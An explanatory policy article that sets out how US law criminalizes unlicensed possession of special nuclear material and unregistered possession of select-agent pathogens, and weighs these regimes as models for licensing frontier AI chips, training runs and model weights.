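# Criminal licensing of nuclear material and dangerous pathogens as a model for licensing frontier AI compute

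## What is a criminal licensing regime, and what would licensing frontier compute mean?

US federal law makes it a crime to hold or produce certain nuclear materials without a license, or to possess certain pathogens and toxins without registering with the government. The nuclear rule comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and applies to *special nuclear material*, which means plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues the licenses. The pathogen rule applies to *select agents*, the pathogens and toxins that the government lists because they could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture run that program. Some AI policy researchers and some members of Congress want comparable controls on *frontier compute*, meaning enough specialized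 processors to train the most capable AI models.

### Ban first, then permit

In a criminal licensing regime, Congress bans an activity and an agency lifts the ban for applicants who meet its conditions. Inspectors check that license holders comply. Prosecutors can seek prison terms for people who carry on the activity without permission and for license holders who deliberately break the rules. The section on special nuclear material in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* works this way. No person may acquire, own, possess, import or export the material without a license. The Commission may not grant a license that it finds would harm the common defense or put public health at unreasonable risk, and it may exempt classes or quantities that it finds safe.

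Under much of the law on ordinary products, a company can sell a product without prior permission and pays damages if the product injures someone. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, attributes support for AI licensing to a fear that the harms could be too severe for a system that acts only afterwards. The drawback of licensing is that harmless applicants must also ask permission, and they usually far outnumber the harmful ones.

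A license is government permission, granted in advance and on conditions, without which an activity is unlawful. Registration in the ordinary sense is weaker, a duty to tell an agency who you are, where you work and what you hold. In the select agent program, however, registration is effectively a license. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria must register, but the agency can refuse, and the FBI first runs a background check (a *security risk assessment*) on the people who will have access. An AI proposal that calls for registration could be using the word in either sense.

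Civil and criminal penalties also differ. Under the U.S. Code, the Commission can itself impose a monetary civil penalty for breaching a license term or a rule, or for holding special nuclear material without a license. A criminal penalty requires a prosecutor and a conviction, and it can include prison. The same conduct can lead to either. The Code sets a maximum of ten years in prison for willfully holding special nuclear material without a license. License holders can also be prosecuted, because willfully breaking many of the Commission's rules is a crime under the Code, with a maximum of two years.

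Officials therefore have a good deal of choice about which cases become criminal. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement* (2025), staff deciding whether to send a case to the Justice Department should consider the harm or risk of harm, the suspect's potential gain and expertise, and any evidence that the suspect knew the conduct was unlawful. The health department published the same factors in summer 2025, as the law firm Husch Blackwell noted in *Trump administration clarifies criminal enforcement priorities*.

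### Crimes of having and crimes of harming

A *possession offense* is a crime of having a thing without authority, whether or not the holder does harm or intends any. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, someone who knowingly keeps a select agent without the required registration faces up to five years in prison, and the prosecutor need not show a plan, a victim or a motive. The maximum rises to ten years for possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, and to life for keeping one for use as a weapon. The Code also has a nuclear crime of harm, which covers anyone who handles nuclear material without lawful authority and thereby knowingly causes death or serious injury.

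Possession offenses are useful because they let the police act before anyone uses the material. But they also cover people who are careless or merely curious, so much depends on what the law requires the accused to have known.

Congress bans some dangerous things instead of licensing them. Private possession of the smallpox virus carries a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison, with an exception only for work by or under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Licensing makes sense only where Congress wants private people to continue a dangerous activity under supervision.

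### What "knowingly" and "willfully" mean

Suppose a city requires a permit to sell food on the street, and a woman sells tamales from a cart without one. She knows that she is selling food and that she has no permit, so she is acting *knowingly*, even if she has never heard of the permit rule. Now suppose she posts her nephew on the corner to watch for inspectors and folds up the cart when he whistles. She understands that she is breaking the law, so she is acting *willfully*, though she could not name the ordinance.

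In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court distinguished "willfully" from "knowingly" in the case of a man who sold pistols on Brooklyn street corners without a federal dealer's license. He had used stand-in buyers in Ohio and promised them that he would file off the serial numbers. Prosecutors had no evidence that he knew of the federal licensing requirement, but the Court held that "willfully" required proof only that he knew his conduct was unlawful, which the stand-in buyers and the promise about serial numbers showed. "Knowingly" normally requires only awareness of the facts. The Court cited an earlier case on unregistered machine guns, in which the government had to prove that the owner knew what kind of weapon he had, but not that he knew having it was illegal.

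Neither word is perfectly stable. Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, a survey for the Congressional Research Service, points out that federal law has no general definitions of them and that "willfully" shifts from statute to statute. Two of the variations bear on AI:

- With highly technical laws, above all the tax code, courts have sometimes required proof that the defendant knew the specific legal duty, because an innocent person could so easily stumble into a violation. A crime defined by a count of arithmetic operations looks at least as technical as a tax rule, and a court might well treat it the same way.
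- Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A defendant who believes that a fact is very probably true, and takes active steps to avoid confirming it, gets no benefit from the gap. A data center owner who arranged never to learn what a suspicious tenant was computing could run into this doctrine.

Possessing special nuclear material without a license is a crime when done willfully, while unregistered possession of a select agent is a crime when done knowingly. On an ordinary reading of those terms, ignorance of the law can defeat the nuclear charge but not the pathogen charge.

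### Chips, data centers, training runs and weights

A frontier AI model is a program whose behavior depends on an enormous set of numbers called *model weights*. Before training, the weights are random and the model can do nothing useful. A *training run* is the computation that makes it useful. The model processes a huge body of data, and after each portion the software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's output. The natural measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes.

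*AI chips* are processors built to do very many of these operations at once. Developers need thousands of them linked together in *data centers*, which are buildings with enough power and cooling to run them. Many developers own neither the chips nor the data centers and, as Smith describes, rent them from or form partnerships with companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. A training run produces the finished weights, which are a file. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model through a website, or publish the file, as Meta did with its Llama models, after which anyone can download and modify it.

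### Three things a license could cover

"Licensing compute" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters, because a different person breaks the law in each version.

The license could cover the chips or the data center that houses them. The owner of the hardware would then need permission, much as the owner of enriched uranium does. The license would apply regardless of what the chips were computing, and the same chips can both train a model and answer customers' questions. A March 2026 bill would go further than licensing by halting new AI data center projects until Congress passes comprehensive legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

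A license could instead apply to the training run, so that the developer needs permission for the activity, whoever owns the machines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches how a government might introduce this requirement in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and finally wait for approval before starting. The assessment might be a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators must produce. Belfield compares the final stage to the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

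The license could instead apply to a model's weights, covering either deployment or possession. Under a deployment license, a developer could hold the weights without approval but would need approval to offer the model to the public. The bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 contains such a rule for advanced systems, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A possession license would go further by making it illegal to hold the weights without one, which is closer to the pathogen law.

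A legislature could combine these. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for its high-performance data centers, and OpenAI would apply for a second license to train a model in one of them and a third to release it. Smith also considers a single license that a developer must obtain before starting and keep in good standing throughout, and a deployment license with conditions on how the developer trained the model. Smith's objection to regulating deployment alone seems right to me, because a foreign government could steal the weights from a badly secured cluster before the developer applied to deploy the model.

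### The 10^26 line

A compute licensing law needs a threshold, since no one proposes to license every computer. The threshold usually proposed is 10^26 operations used to train a single model. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take a little over 3,000 years to reach it, while 20,000 such chips running continuously would take about 58 days.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used this figure to trigger reporting, and although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, legislators have written the same number into several US bills. Their real concern is what a model can do, but Belfield explains that they count operations because developers know the size of a run before it begins, whereas they often discover a model's abilities only after training or even after release. A size threshold also applies only to the few companies that can afford such runs.

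The threshold of 10^26 operations is a rough proxy for danger, and it becomes outdated quickly. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, and its predecessor GPT-2 at one ten-thousandth of GPT-4. After another ten-thousandfold increase, which Belfield thought possible by 2030, frontier models would far exceed 10^26 operations, and the threshold would have to rise to keep covering only a handful of models. Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because they let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations. Belfield concedes that the whole case for governing AI through compute would weaken if algorithms improved in this way or if more computation stopped yielding better models.

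A rough threshold can be adequate for a reporting rule, but in a criminal licensing statute the threshold would mark where the ban begins, and prosecutors would presumably have to show that the developer knew the training run had crossed it.

### Why plutonium and pathogens

Among licensing regimes, those for nuclear material and dangerous pathogens are the usual comparison for frontier AI because both restrict dangerous materials before anyone is harmed, back their rules with prison terms, and allow lawful private use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees commercial power reactors, nuclear medicine, and industrial and academic uses of nuclear material. Hospitals and universities can likewise work with select agents under regulation. Advocates of AI licensing want a similar arrangement, in which companies can still build models but the state can stop a particular one.

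Belfield adds a practical argument for the nuclear comparison. Frontier training needs large, visible, expensive sites and a steady supply of chips that very few firms can make. By Belfield's count, each item on the international control list for nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

Unlike plutonium, which is inherently dangerous and which an inspector can identify, an AI chip is harmless on its own. The danger of a model trained on such chips depends on abilities that its developer may not yet have measured.

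How much this matters depends on three features of the older regimes. Registration requires things that an agency can list and count, and chips are easier to count than copies of a file. Possession crimes require that people can tell when they have the forbidden thing. Enforcement by inspection requires that an inspector can tell a lawful operation from an unlawful one, which in a data center means telling one computation from another.

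## What does the Atomic Energy Act make a crime?

The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to possess plutonium, enriched uranium or a reactor without a license, or to possess an atomic weapon at all. The federal government owned all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country from 1946 until 1964, when Congress gave up that ownership and made unlicensed possession a crime in its present form.

### From government property to private property

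The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all "fissionable material", which meant plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else the Commission found able to release substantial energy in a chain reaction. Existing owners lost their title and received compensation. The Commission could distribute material to researchers and doctors, but never enough for one applicant to make a bomb, and it had to take the material back from anyone who broke its safety standards.

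The Commission also owned every plant able to produce a weapon's worth of material in a reasonable time. Private companies operated plants and laboratories only as its contractors. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) traces this arrangement to the Army's wartime practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing after Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, describes the 1946 system as a "virtual Government monopoly" in a short history.

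An unauthorized holder of fissionable material in those years was in much the same position as someone caught with government property. Possessing or transferring the material without the Commission's authorization was unlawful, and the maximum sentence was five years. The law barred private people, without exception, from importing it, exporting it or helping to produce it abroad.

In 1954 the U.S. Congress allowed companies to own reactors under license, but the United States kept title to the uranium and plutonium, which Congress renamed special nuclear material. Companies leased their fuel from the Commission. Every license to hold the material stated that the government kept title and required the holder to protect the government from any resulting damages. The criminal ban in section 57 of the act still applied to special nuclear material "which is the property of the United States".

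Ten years later President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, said government ownership was no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry and promised that government control of the material would continue. In the bill, Congress ended the government's ownership of the material and told the Commission to stop leasing fuel to reactor operators after June 1973. Private ownership of reactor fuel, which had been forbidden before the bill, became compulsory after that date.

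The same bill rewrote section 57, removing the phrase about United States property and adding ownership of the material to the acts that need a license. Until then, an unlicensed holder had something that belonged to the government. Now the holder might have bought the uranium honestly and have good title to it, so the crime is acting without a license.

Congress added that nothing in the bill reduced the Commission's power to regulate. Lyall Johnson, a Commission official, noted in *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* (1966) that the new law also changed how the Commission regulated the material. For example, the 1954 version of section 57 had barred the Commission from distributing material only where that would harm the common defense, and Congress now added unreasonable risk to public health as a ground for refusal.

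AI chips and models have always been privately held, so a law licensing them would start roughly where nuclear law arrived in 1964. The Commission had an advantage over an AI regulator, because it had owned the country's nuclear material for eighteen years and presumably knew who held most of it.

### Special nuclear material: section 57

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954), as amended, defines special nuclear material as plutonium, enriched uranium, anything artificially enriched with them, and any other material that the Commission adds. The definition excludes *source material*, chiefly natural uranium and thorium and their ores. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share, so a laboratory can determine by measurement whether a sample falls within the definition.

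The Commission can extend the criminal statute to new materials without a new act of Congress, but only to materials with a particular physical property, the ability to release substantial atomic energy. The 1954 text required the Commission to find that a material had this property and that adding it served the common defense and security. The President had to agree in writing, and a congressional committee then had thirty days to consider the finding before it took effect.

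Section 57 (42 U.S.C. § 2077) covers transferring, delivering, receiving and possessing the material. One unlicensed sale can therefore implicate the seller, the buyer and anyone who held the package in between. The ban applies to every "person", which the act defines to include individuals, corporations, public and private institutions, states and foreign governments.

The license may be general or specific. A specific license goes to a named applicant. A general license is a rule that gives permission in advance to everyone who fits a description, with no individual application. Congress told the Commission to set the criteria for both according to the material's physical characteristics, quantity and intended use. General licenses keep a universal ban workable because the Commission can reserve individual review for the holdings that concern it.

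The ban has no minimum quantity. The Commission gained its power to grant exemptions in 1974, but any amount it has not exempted or licensed remains illegal. In the AI bills that use 10^26 operations, legislators instead set a threshold below which a developer needs no permission. A law like the Atomic Energy Act is harder to evade by staying just under a threshold, but it makes everyone depend on the agency to write sensible exemptions.

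Within the United States, the Atomic Energy Act controls the production of special nuclear material by licensing the plant and the material it produces. Outside the country, section 57 bans any person from taking part, even indirectly, in developing or producing such material without federal authorization. An American engineer who helped design a foreign plant for separating plutonium could commit this crime without ever touching the material. In 2004, Congress widened the wording to cover people who "participate in the development" of the material as well as those who engage in producing it.

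The Secretary of Energy authorizes foreign work, with the agreement of the State Department and after consulting the NRC and the Departments of Commerce and Defense. The Energy Department's rules also list generally authorized destinations, and a 2024 law requires the Secretary to review that list at least every five years. This part of the nuclear law covers expertise, so it would be the natural precedent for a rule against helping a foreign developer train a frontier model.

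In 1983, Congress added a restriction to section 57 that bars anyone, including the federal government, from using special nuclear material from licensed commercial or research facilities for nuclear explosives. The restriction separates the civilian industry from the weapons program and, unusually, limits the government that issues the licenses.

### Reactors and production plants: section 101

Running a reactor requires a separate license from holding uranium. Section 101 (section 2131 of the U.S. Code) bans people within the United States from manufacturing, possessing, using, transferring, importing or exporting a "utilization facility" or a "production facility" without a license. Utilization facilities are essentially reactors. Production facilities make special nuclear material, for example by separating plutonium from used fuel. The Commission issues one kind of license for commercial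 plants and another for medical therapy and for research and development.

Congress defined these machines by what they can do, not how they are designed, and left the Commission to decide by rule which equipment can make or use special nuclear material in quantities that matter for national defense, or in a way that affects public health. Important parts designed especially for such equipment also count. A compute license would probably need this kind of definition because computing hardware, unlike plutonium, keeps improving, and an agency can revise a rule about capability to keep up.

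The separate licenses let the government intervene at different points. A company that builds a reactor without permission violates section 101 before any fuel arrives. A laboratory may need a license for a small plutonium sample even if it never owns a reactor. Smith's separate AI licenses for data centers and training runs follow the same logic, except that reactor fuel is a physical material and a training run is an activity.

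Uranium enrichment plants produce special nuclear material, but Congress excluded them from the term "production facility" in the licensing chapter, except for exports, and put the rules for licensing them in another part of the act. Someone who enriched uranium secretly would still break section 57, because they would possess special nuclear material without a license.

Section 101 also requires companies that have a license to act "under and in accordance with" it, so a company that operated its reactor in a way the license forbade could arguably violate section 101 itself, not just a Commission rule. The maximum prison term for violating section 101 is five times as long as for violating a Commission rule.

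### Atomic weapons: section 92

No private person can get a license for an atomic weapon. Section 92 (section 2122 in the US Code) bans anyone from knowingly making, acquiring, possessing, transferring or using an atomic weapon, or helping to develop one, except under the section that authorizes the government's own weapons work. The ban applies inside and outside the United States. It covers Americans who act abroad and foreigners whose offense is against an American abroad or against property the US government owns, leases or uses.

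The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device, or to help develop one. A missile or aircraft that carries the device does not count if it is separable. Purpose is harder to prove than the composition of a metal sample, but few people could plausibly claim an innocent purpose for a nuclear bomb. A purpose test would be much harder to apply to a frontier AI model, since a hospital and a malware author can use the same weights.

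Until 2004, the weapons ban shared a penalty provision with sections 57 and 101, so a person who built a bomb without intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced at most ten years in prison, the same maximum as for unlicensed uranium. That year Congress moved the weapons offense into its own subsection with a minimum of 25 years. Congress also dropped the requirement that prosecutors prove a willful violation, and section 92 now requires only that the person acted knowingly.

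In 2023, Congress made it a minor offense under section 92 to block a vehicle in which federal couriers are carrying weapons or nuclear material, with a maximum fine of $1,000. The penalty provision still prescribes at least 25 years in prison for anyone who violates section 92. A court would presumably apply the smaller and more specific penalty to a protester who sat down in front of a truck, but Congress did not change the wording to make that clear.

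### The penalties

Sections 2272 and 2273 of the U.S. Code contain the penalties for these offenses and for breaches of many other nuclear rules. (Other sections punish the disclosure of secret nuclear data.)

| Provision | Conduct | Prison | Fine stated in the section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2272(a) | Willfully violating section 57 (material) or section 101 (facilities), or unlawfully interfering with a government recapture or entry | Up to 10 years | Up to $10,000 |
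| 2272(a) | The same, with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Any term of years, or life | Up to $20,000 |
| 2272(b) | Violating section 92 (atomic weapons) | 25 years to life | Up to $2 million |
| 2272(b) | Using a weapon, or possessing one and threatening to use it | 30 years to life | Up to $2 million |
| 2272(b) | Violating section 92 where someone dies as a result | Life | Up to $2 million |
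| 2273(a) | Willfully violating other parts of the act, or certain Commission rules and orders | Up to 2 years | Up to $5,000 |
| 2273(a) | The same, with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Up to 20 years | Up to $20,000 |
| 2273(b) | Knowing and willful violations by people at reactor builders and suppliers that impair, or could have impaired, a basic safety component | Up to 2 years | Up to $25,000 a day; $50,000 a day for a repeat offense |
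| 2273(c) | Knowing and willful violations by people at indemnified Energy Department contractors and their suppliers that cause, or would have caused, a nuclear incident | Up to 2 years; 5 for a repeat offense | Up to $25,000; $50,000 for a repeat offense |

Congress set the small fines of $5,000, $10,000 and $20,000 in 1946 and has never changed them. A general sentencing statute now allows courts to fine an individual up to $250,000 for a felony, even where an older law sets a lower figure, unless that law exempts the offense, as section 2273(c) does.

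The prison terms have changed more. The 1946 act set a five-year maximum for unauthorized possession but allowed death or life imprisonment if the offender intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended the sentence. An offender who meant only to help a foreign nation faced at most twenty years. In 1969 Congress doubled the ordinary maximum to ten years and abolished the death penalty for these offenses. Current law allows a life sentence for either intent.

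A prosecutor therefore needs to prove only willful unlicensed possession to convict. That offense carries up to ten years in prison, and evidence of a plan to help a foreign power raises the maximum to life. A legislator could copy this structure to treat a careless AI developer differently from someone who sends model weights to a foreign intelligence service, without writing two separate crimes.

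Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum sentence as the completed offense. This is harsher than ordinary federal law, which has no general crime of attempt and a five-year maximum under the general conspiracy statute. The rule makes sense for a substance that the authorities want to intercept before anyone gets it. A buyer who pays for plutonium and receives a worthless metal can go to prison for the attempt, despite never having possessed special nuclear material.

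### Who decides on a prosecution

For decades Congress barred prosecutions under the act's main criminal sections unless the Attorney General expressly directed them, an unusually senior level of approval. The 1946 act applied this requirement to cases about secret data, and the 1954 rewrite extended it to offenses involving material, facilities and weapons.

Congress removed the requirement in 1990, which let federal prosecutors handle nuclear cases more like other federal crimes, without the Attorney General's approval for each one. A similar requirement in an AI statute would have the same advantages and drawbacks. It would discourage local prosecutors from bringing ill-judged cases about a technology that few lawyers understand. It would also slow ordinary cases and leave the decision to a political appointee, which could be a worry when the suspects are among the country's largest companies.

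### Commission rules as crimes

The two-year penalty in section 2273(a) applies to violations of rules and orders that the Commission issues under certain powers, including those to set safety standards, prevent the loss or theft of material, and require records, reports and inspections. A manager who knowingly falsifies a required record, understanding that this is unlawful, can therefore commit a federal crime even though Congress never voted on the rule requiring the record.

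The 1946 act already made it a two-year offense to break the Commission's rules on safety, inspections and the reporting of source material. Attaching criminal penalties to an agency's rules allows the technical requirements to change without new legislation. This would be valuable in AI, where an evaluation method or security standard might be obsolete within a year. The drawback is that people can go to prison for breaking rules that officials wrote and can change. The requirement of willfulness reduces this problem considerably, since an employee who misunderstood a new reporting form would not be guilty.

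Section 2273(a) is also a catch-all. In 1969 Congress limited it to violations for which the act has no specific criminal penalty, so a prosecutor cannot use it instead of section 2272 to charge unlicensed possession of uranium as a two-year offense.

### Directors, suppliers and employees

The act's general offenses apply to individuals as well as companies. In 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, Congress added section 2273(b), which covers directors, officers and employees of companies that build licensed reactors or supply their components, even if the company does not hold the license itself. An employee of a valve manufacturer, for example, can face prison for knowingly and willfully breaking a Commission rule if the violation significantly impairs a part needed to contain the coolant, shut the reactor down safely or prevent a large release of radioactivity.

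A violation can be a crime even if no accident occurs, as long as it could have caused a significant impairment had nobody detected it. Builders and component manufacturers must display the text of the provision prominently at their sites to warn workers. The provision extends criminal liability beyond the license holder to people whose work the license holder must trust. In AI, the equivalent employees might work for a cloud provider or chip supplier rather than the developer.

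Section 2273(c), from 1988, applies to private contractors whose liability the Energy Department has agreed to cover if a nuclear accident harms the public, and to their subcontractors and suppliers. The threshold is higher than in the 1980 provision, because the violation must have caused a nuclear incident or be one that would have caused an incident if undetected. The act defines an incident as an occurrence in which the hazardous properties of nuclear material cause injury, death or property damage.

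Combining indemnity with personal liability is reasonable, because a contractor that the government protects against damages claims has less financial reason to be careful. A possible prison term for its managers restores some of that incentive. Congress would have a similar reason to consider personal liability if it ever offered AI developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for accepting a license.

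### Taking the material back

Under section 108 of the act, if Congress declares a war or a national emergency, the Commission may suspend licenses where it judges this necessary for the common defense and security. It may also order the recapture of special nuclear material or the operation of a licensed facility, and order its agents to enter a plant for either purpose. The government must pay just compensation for any damage. The section's heading in the U.S. Code's *Development and Control of Atomic Energy* (2014), "Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency", mentions only the first of these powers.

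The recapture power began in the period of government ownership, when it meant recovering the government's own uranium. The 1954 act made every license to possess special nuclear material subject to it. When Congress ended government title in 1964, it deleted the license condition on ownership but kept the one on recapture. Private owners therefore bought their fuel knowing that the government could reclaim it in an emergency. Congress also gave the Commission a broader power that year to requisition or condemn special nuclear material for the purposes of the act, again with compensation.

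Interfering with a recapture or an entry under section 108 is also a crime, as is attempting or conspiring to do so. The maximum sentence is ten years, the same as for unlicensed possession, or life if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The U.S. Code requires that a person "unlawfully" interferes, but does not repeat the word "willfully". A plant owner who locked the gates against federal agents would risk prosecution, and so would employees who agreed to help.

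A law letting the government take over data centers could use similar language. But while recapturing plutonium removes it from the holder, seizing a server does not remove copies of the model weights stored elsewhere.

### Related crimes in Title 18

Two sections of Title 18, the general criminal code, cover nuclear crimes that do not depend on the licensing system. Congress passed section 831 in 1982 to carry out a treaty on protecting nuclear material. It covers theft, robbery and fraud involving nuclear material, unauthorized handling that causes death or serious injury, and certain threats. Its definition of nuclear material is wider than that of special nuclear material and includes refined natural uranium. The basic offenses carry up to 20 years in prison, and knowingly causing a death can bring a life sentence.

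Congress enacted Section 832 in 2004, when it also toughened the atomic weapons ban. The section makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to willfully participate in or knowingly provide material support to a nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons program run by a designated terrorist organization or a state sponsor of terrorism. Developing or possessing a radiological weapon without lawful authority is a separate crime, punishable by up to life in prison. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material and need not involve a nuclear explosion, so its maker might use a hospital or industrial source that is not special nuclear material.

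## When is possessing a dangerous pathogen a crime?

Possessing a dangerous pathogen is a federal crime if the holder wants it as a weapon, has a type or amount that no peaceful purpose justifies, belongs to a group that Congress has barred from having it, or has not registered it with the government. Congress added these grounds between 1990 and 2002. Pathogen law began with almost no control over possession and tightened, unlike nuclear law, which loosened after starting as a government monopoly. As late as summer 2001, a private laboratory could keep anthrax bacteria without telling anyone, provided it did not want them as a weapon.

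### How control widened

In the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which became law in May 1990, Congress banned the possession of biological agents and toxins for use as weapons. The act implemented the Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, and Congress stated that it did not intend to restrict peaceful research. Prosecutors had to prove a hostile purpose, so ordinary laboratories had no new duties.

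In 1996 Congress found that both the transfer and the possession of dangerous biological agents needed regulation, and that people with legitimate objectives should keep their access. These findings are reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (2010). But the rules that followed covered only transfers, so a laboratory that already had a dangerous culture and never sent it anywhere had nothing to report. An individual who broke the rules risked up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2004).

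In the fall of 2001, mailed letters containing anthrax killed five people and sickened 17. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) cites an estimate of more than $5 billion for the disruption. In October 2001, Congress created two possession offenses in the USA PATRIOT Act. The Act made it a crime for anyone to possess a biological agent without a reasonable peaceful justification, and for *restricted persons*, such as felons and fugitives, to possess select agents for any reason.

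The government still did not know which laboratories held which agents. In the Bioterrorism Act of June 2002, Congress gave everyone who held a listed agent 90 days to notify the health department. It also ordered the department to write rules for possession and made unregistered possession a crime from the day those rules took effect, in February 2003. Congress told the department to phase in the rules with as little disruption to existing research as possible. A legislature that wanted to license AI chips already in private hands could likewise require owners to declare them first and introduce prison terms for unlicensed possession later.

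### Weapons and unjustified possession: section 175

Section 175 of Title 18 applies to any microorganism or toxin that can cause death or disease, whether or not it is on the government's list of select agents. Salmonella is not on the list, but a person who grows it to contaminate a restaurant's food could face life in prison under section 175(a), which covers possession for use as a weapon. The ban extends to offenses abroad by or against Americans, and since 1996 it has covered attempts, threats and conspiracies.

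Congress changed the meaning of "for use as a weapon" in 2001. The original definition excluded possession for peaceful purposes, such as research or protection against disease. The current one includes possession for any purpose that is not peaceful. Read literally, it would let a prosecutor seek a life sentence by proving that the purpose was not peaceful, without proving a plan to attack anybody.

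Under section 175(b), the ten-year offense, the jury decides whether a peaceful purpose would reasonably justify the type and quantity of the agent in the circumstances. The prosecutor does not have to prove the defendant's purpose. This flexible test can cover an agent that nobody thought to list, but a scientist with an unusual collection cannot be sure in advance what a jury would find reasonable. Registering the laboratory does not remove this uncertainty, because section 175(b) has no exception for registered laboratories.

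### Status and registration: section 175b

Section 175b defines three crimes. It applies only to listed agents, and the holder's purpose is irrelevant. A graduate student who keeps an unregistered vial of plague bacteria for a thesis on vaccines commits the same offense as someone who keeps one as a curiosity.

A restricted person may not ship, transport, receive or possess a select agent. The only stated exception is for authorized US government activity. Anyone who "knowingly violates" this ban faces up to ten years in prison. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court read the same words in federal gun law to require that defendants knew of the status that barred them from having a gun. Its reasoning would probably extend to pathogens.

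Transferring a dangerous pathogen to an unregistered person carries a maximum sentence of five years. The sender is guilty if he knows, or "has reasonable cause to believe", that the recipient is unregistered. A supplier who overlooked obvious warning signs could therefore be convicted despite honestly thinking that the customer was registered, which gives suppliers a strong reason to check. A law on AI chips could give dealers and cloud companies the same incentive.

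**Possession without registration.** Knowingly keeping an unregistered select agent carries up to five years, and ignorance of the rule is probably no defense.

The Agriculture Department keeps its own list of agents that threaten animals and plants. The crimes of transfer and unregistered possession cover this list too, but the ban that applies to restricted persons does not. A felon caught with a virus that is only on this list would therefore face five years instead of ten.

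Section 175b, unlike the Atomic Energy Act, has no attempt provision. Someone who orders ricin, a plant toxin, and receives harmless powder has not possessed a select agent. Prosecutors would need another charge, such as an attempt under section 175(a), which requires proof of a weapons purpose.

A criminal law that relies on an agency's list can also fail because the agency renumbers its rules. In 2004 Congress defined the agents covered by section 175b as those in two numbered sections of the health department's rules. The department renumbered the rules when it finished revising them in March 2005 (Federal Register 2005). One of the two numbers now belonged to the list of agents that the health and agriculture departments regulate jointly, and the other to a set of exemptions. The department's main list, which includes ricin and the Ebola virus, had moved to a section that the statute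 did not cite. The department had added a note stating which lists counted for section 175b, but it put the note in an old appendix that the amended statute no longer mentioned. Congress corrected the reference in July 2019, after a federal court had dismissed a ricin charge on this ground in *United States v. Gibbs*. The statute now cites all of the department's select agent rules, so renumbering within them should not cause the same problem again.

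### Who is a restricted person

Congress defined restricted persons by legal status. The categories are close to those in the federal law on who may own a gun, and the FBI's *Bioterrorism Preparedness Act Entity/Individual Information* (2023), the form that applicants fill in, explains most of them in more detail. They are:

- people under indictment for a crime with a maximum sentence of more than a year, and people convicted of one, even if the judge imposed only probation
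- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled substances, including marijuana users in states where the drug is legal
- people whom a court or other authority has found to be mentally incompetent, or dangerous because of mental illness, or has committed to a mental institution (a voluntary stay does not count)
- people who are in the United States unlawfully
- nationals of a country that the State Department has designated a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents
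- people of any nationality who act for the government of such a country
- people with a dishonorable discharge from the US armed forces
- members and agents of terrorist organizations

Section 175b has no procedure for waiving these bars in deserving cases. People with an old felony conviction can stop being restricted if they persuade the state to expunge it or obtain a pardon. The rules can also restrict people by accident. If a foreign scientist applies before arriving in the United States, the immigration check finds no lawful entry, and the FBI classifies the scientist as a restricted person.

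A person's status, such as being a felon or a fugitive, is easy to check and hard to dispute, which suits a criminal statute, but it is a crude guide to who is dangerous. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a researcher at an Army laboratory whose job gave him access to anthrax. He died before prosecutors charged him. A ban on felons and fugitives would probably not stop someone like him.

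### How a laboratory becomes lawful

A laboratory that wants to work with select agents applies to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is part of the health department, or to the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* sets out the health department's powers, and the detailed requirements are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins*.

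The applicant must have a lawful purpose, and the agency may inspect the site before deciding. A certificate of registration lasts at most three years and covers one physical location, named agents and named activities. The laboratory needs prior approval to add an agent or change what it does with one. A few kinds of experiment need separate permission, including some that could make an agent harder to treat. The government keeps a national database of who holds which agents and where, and may not release it under freedom of information law.

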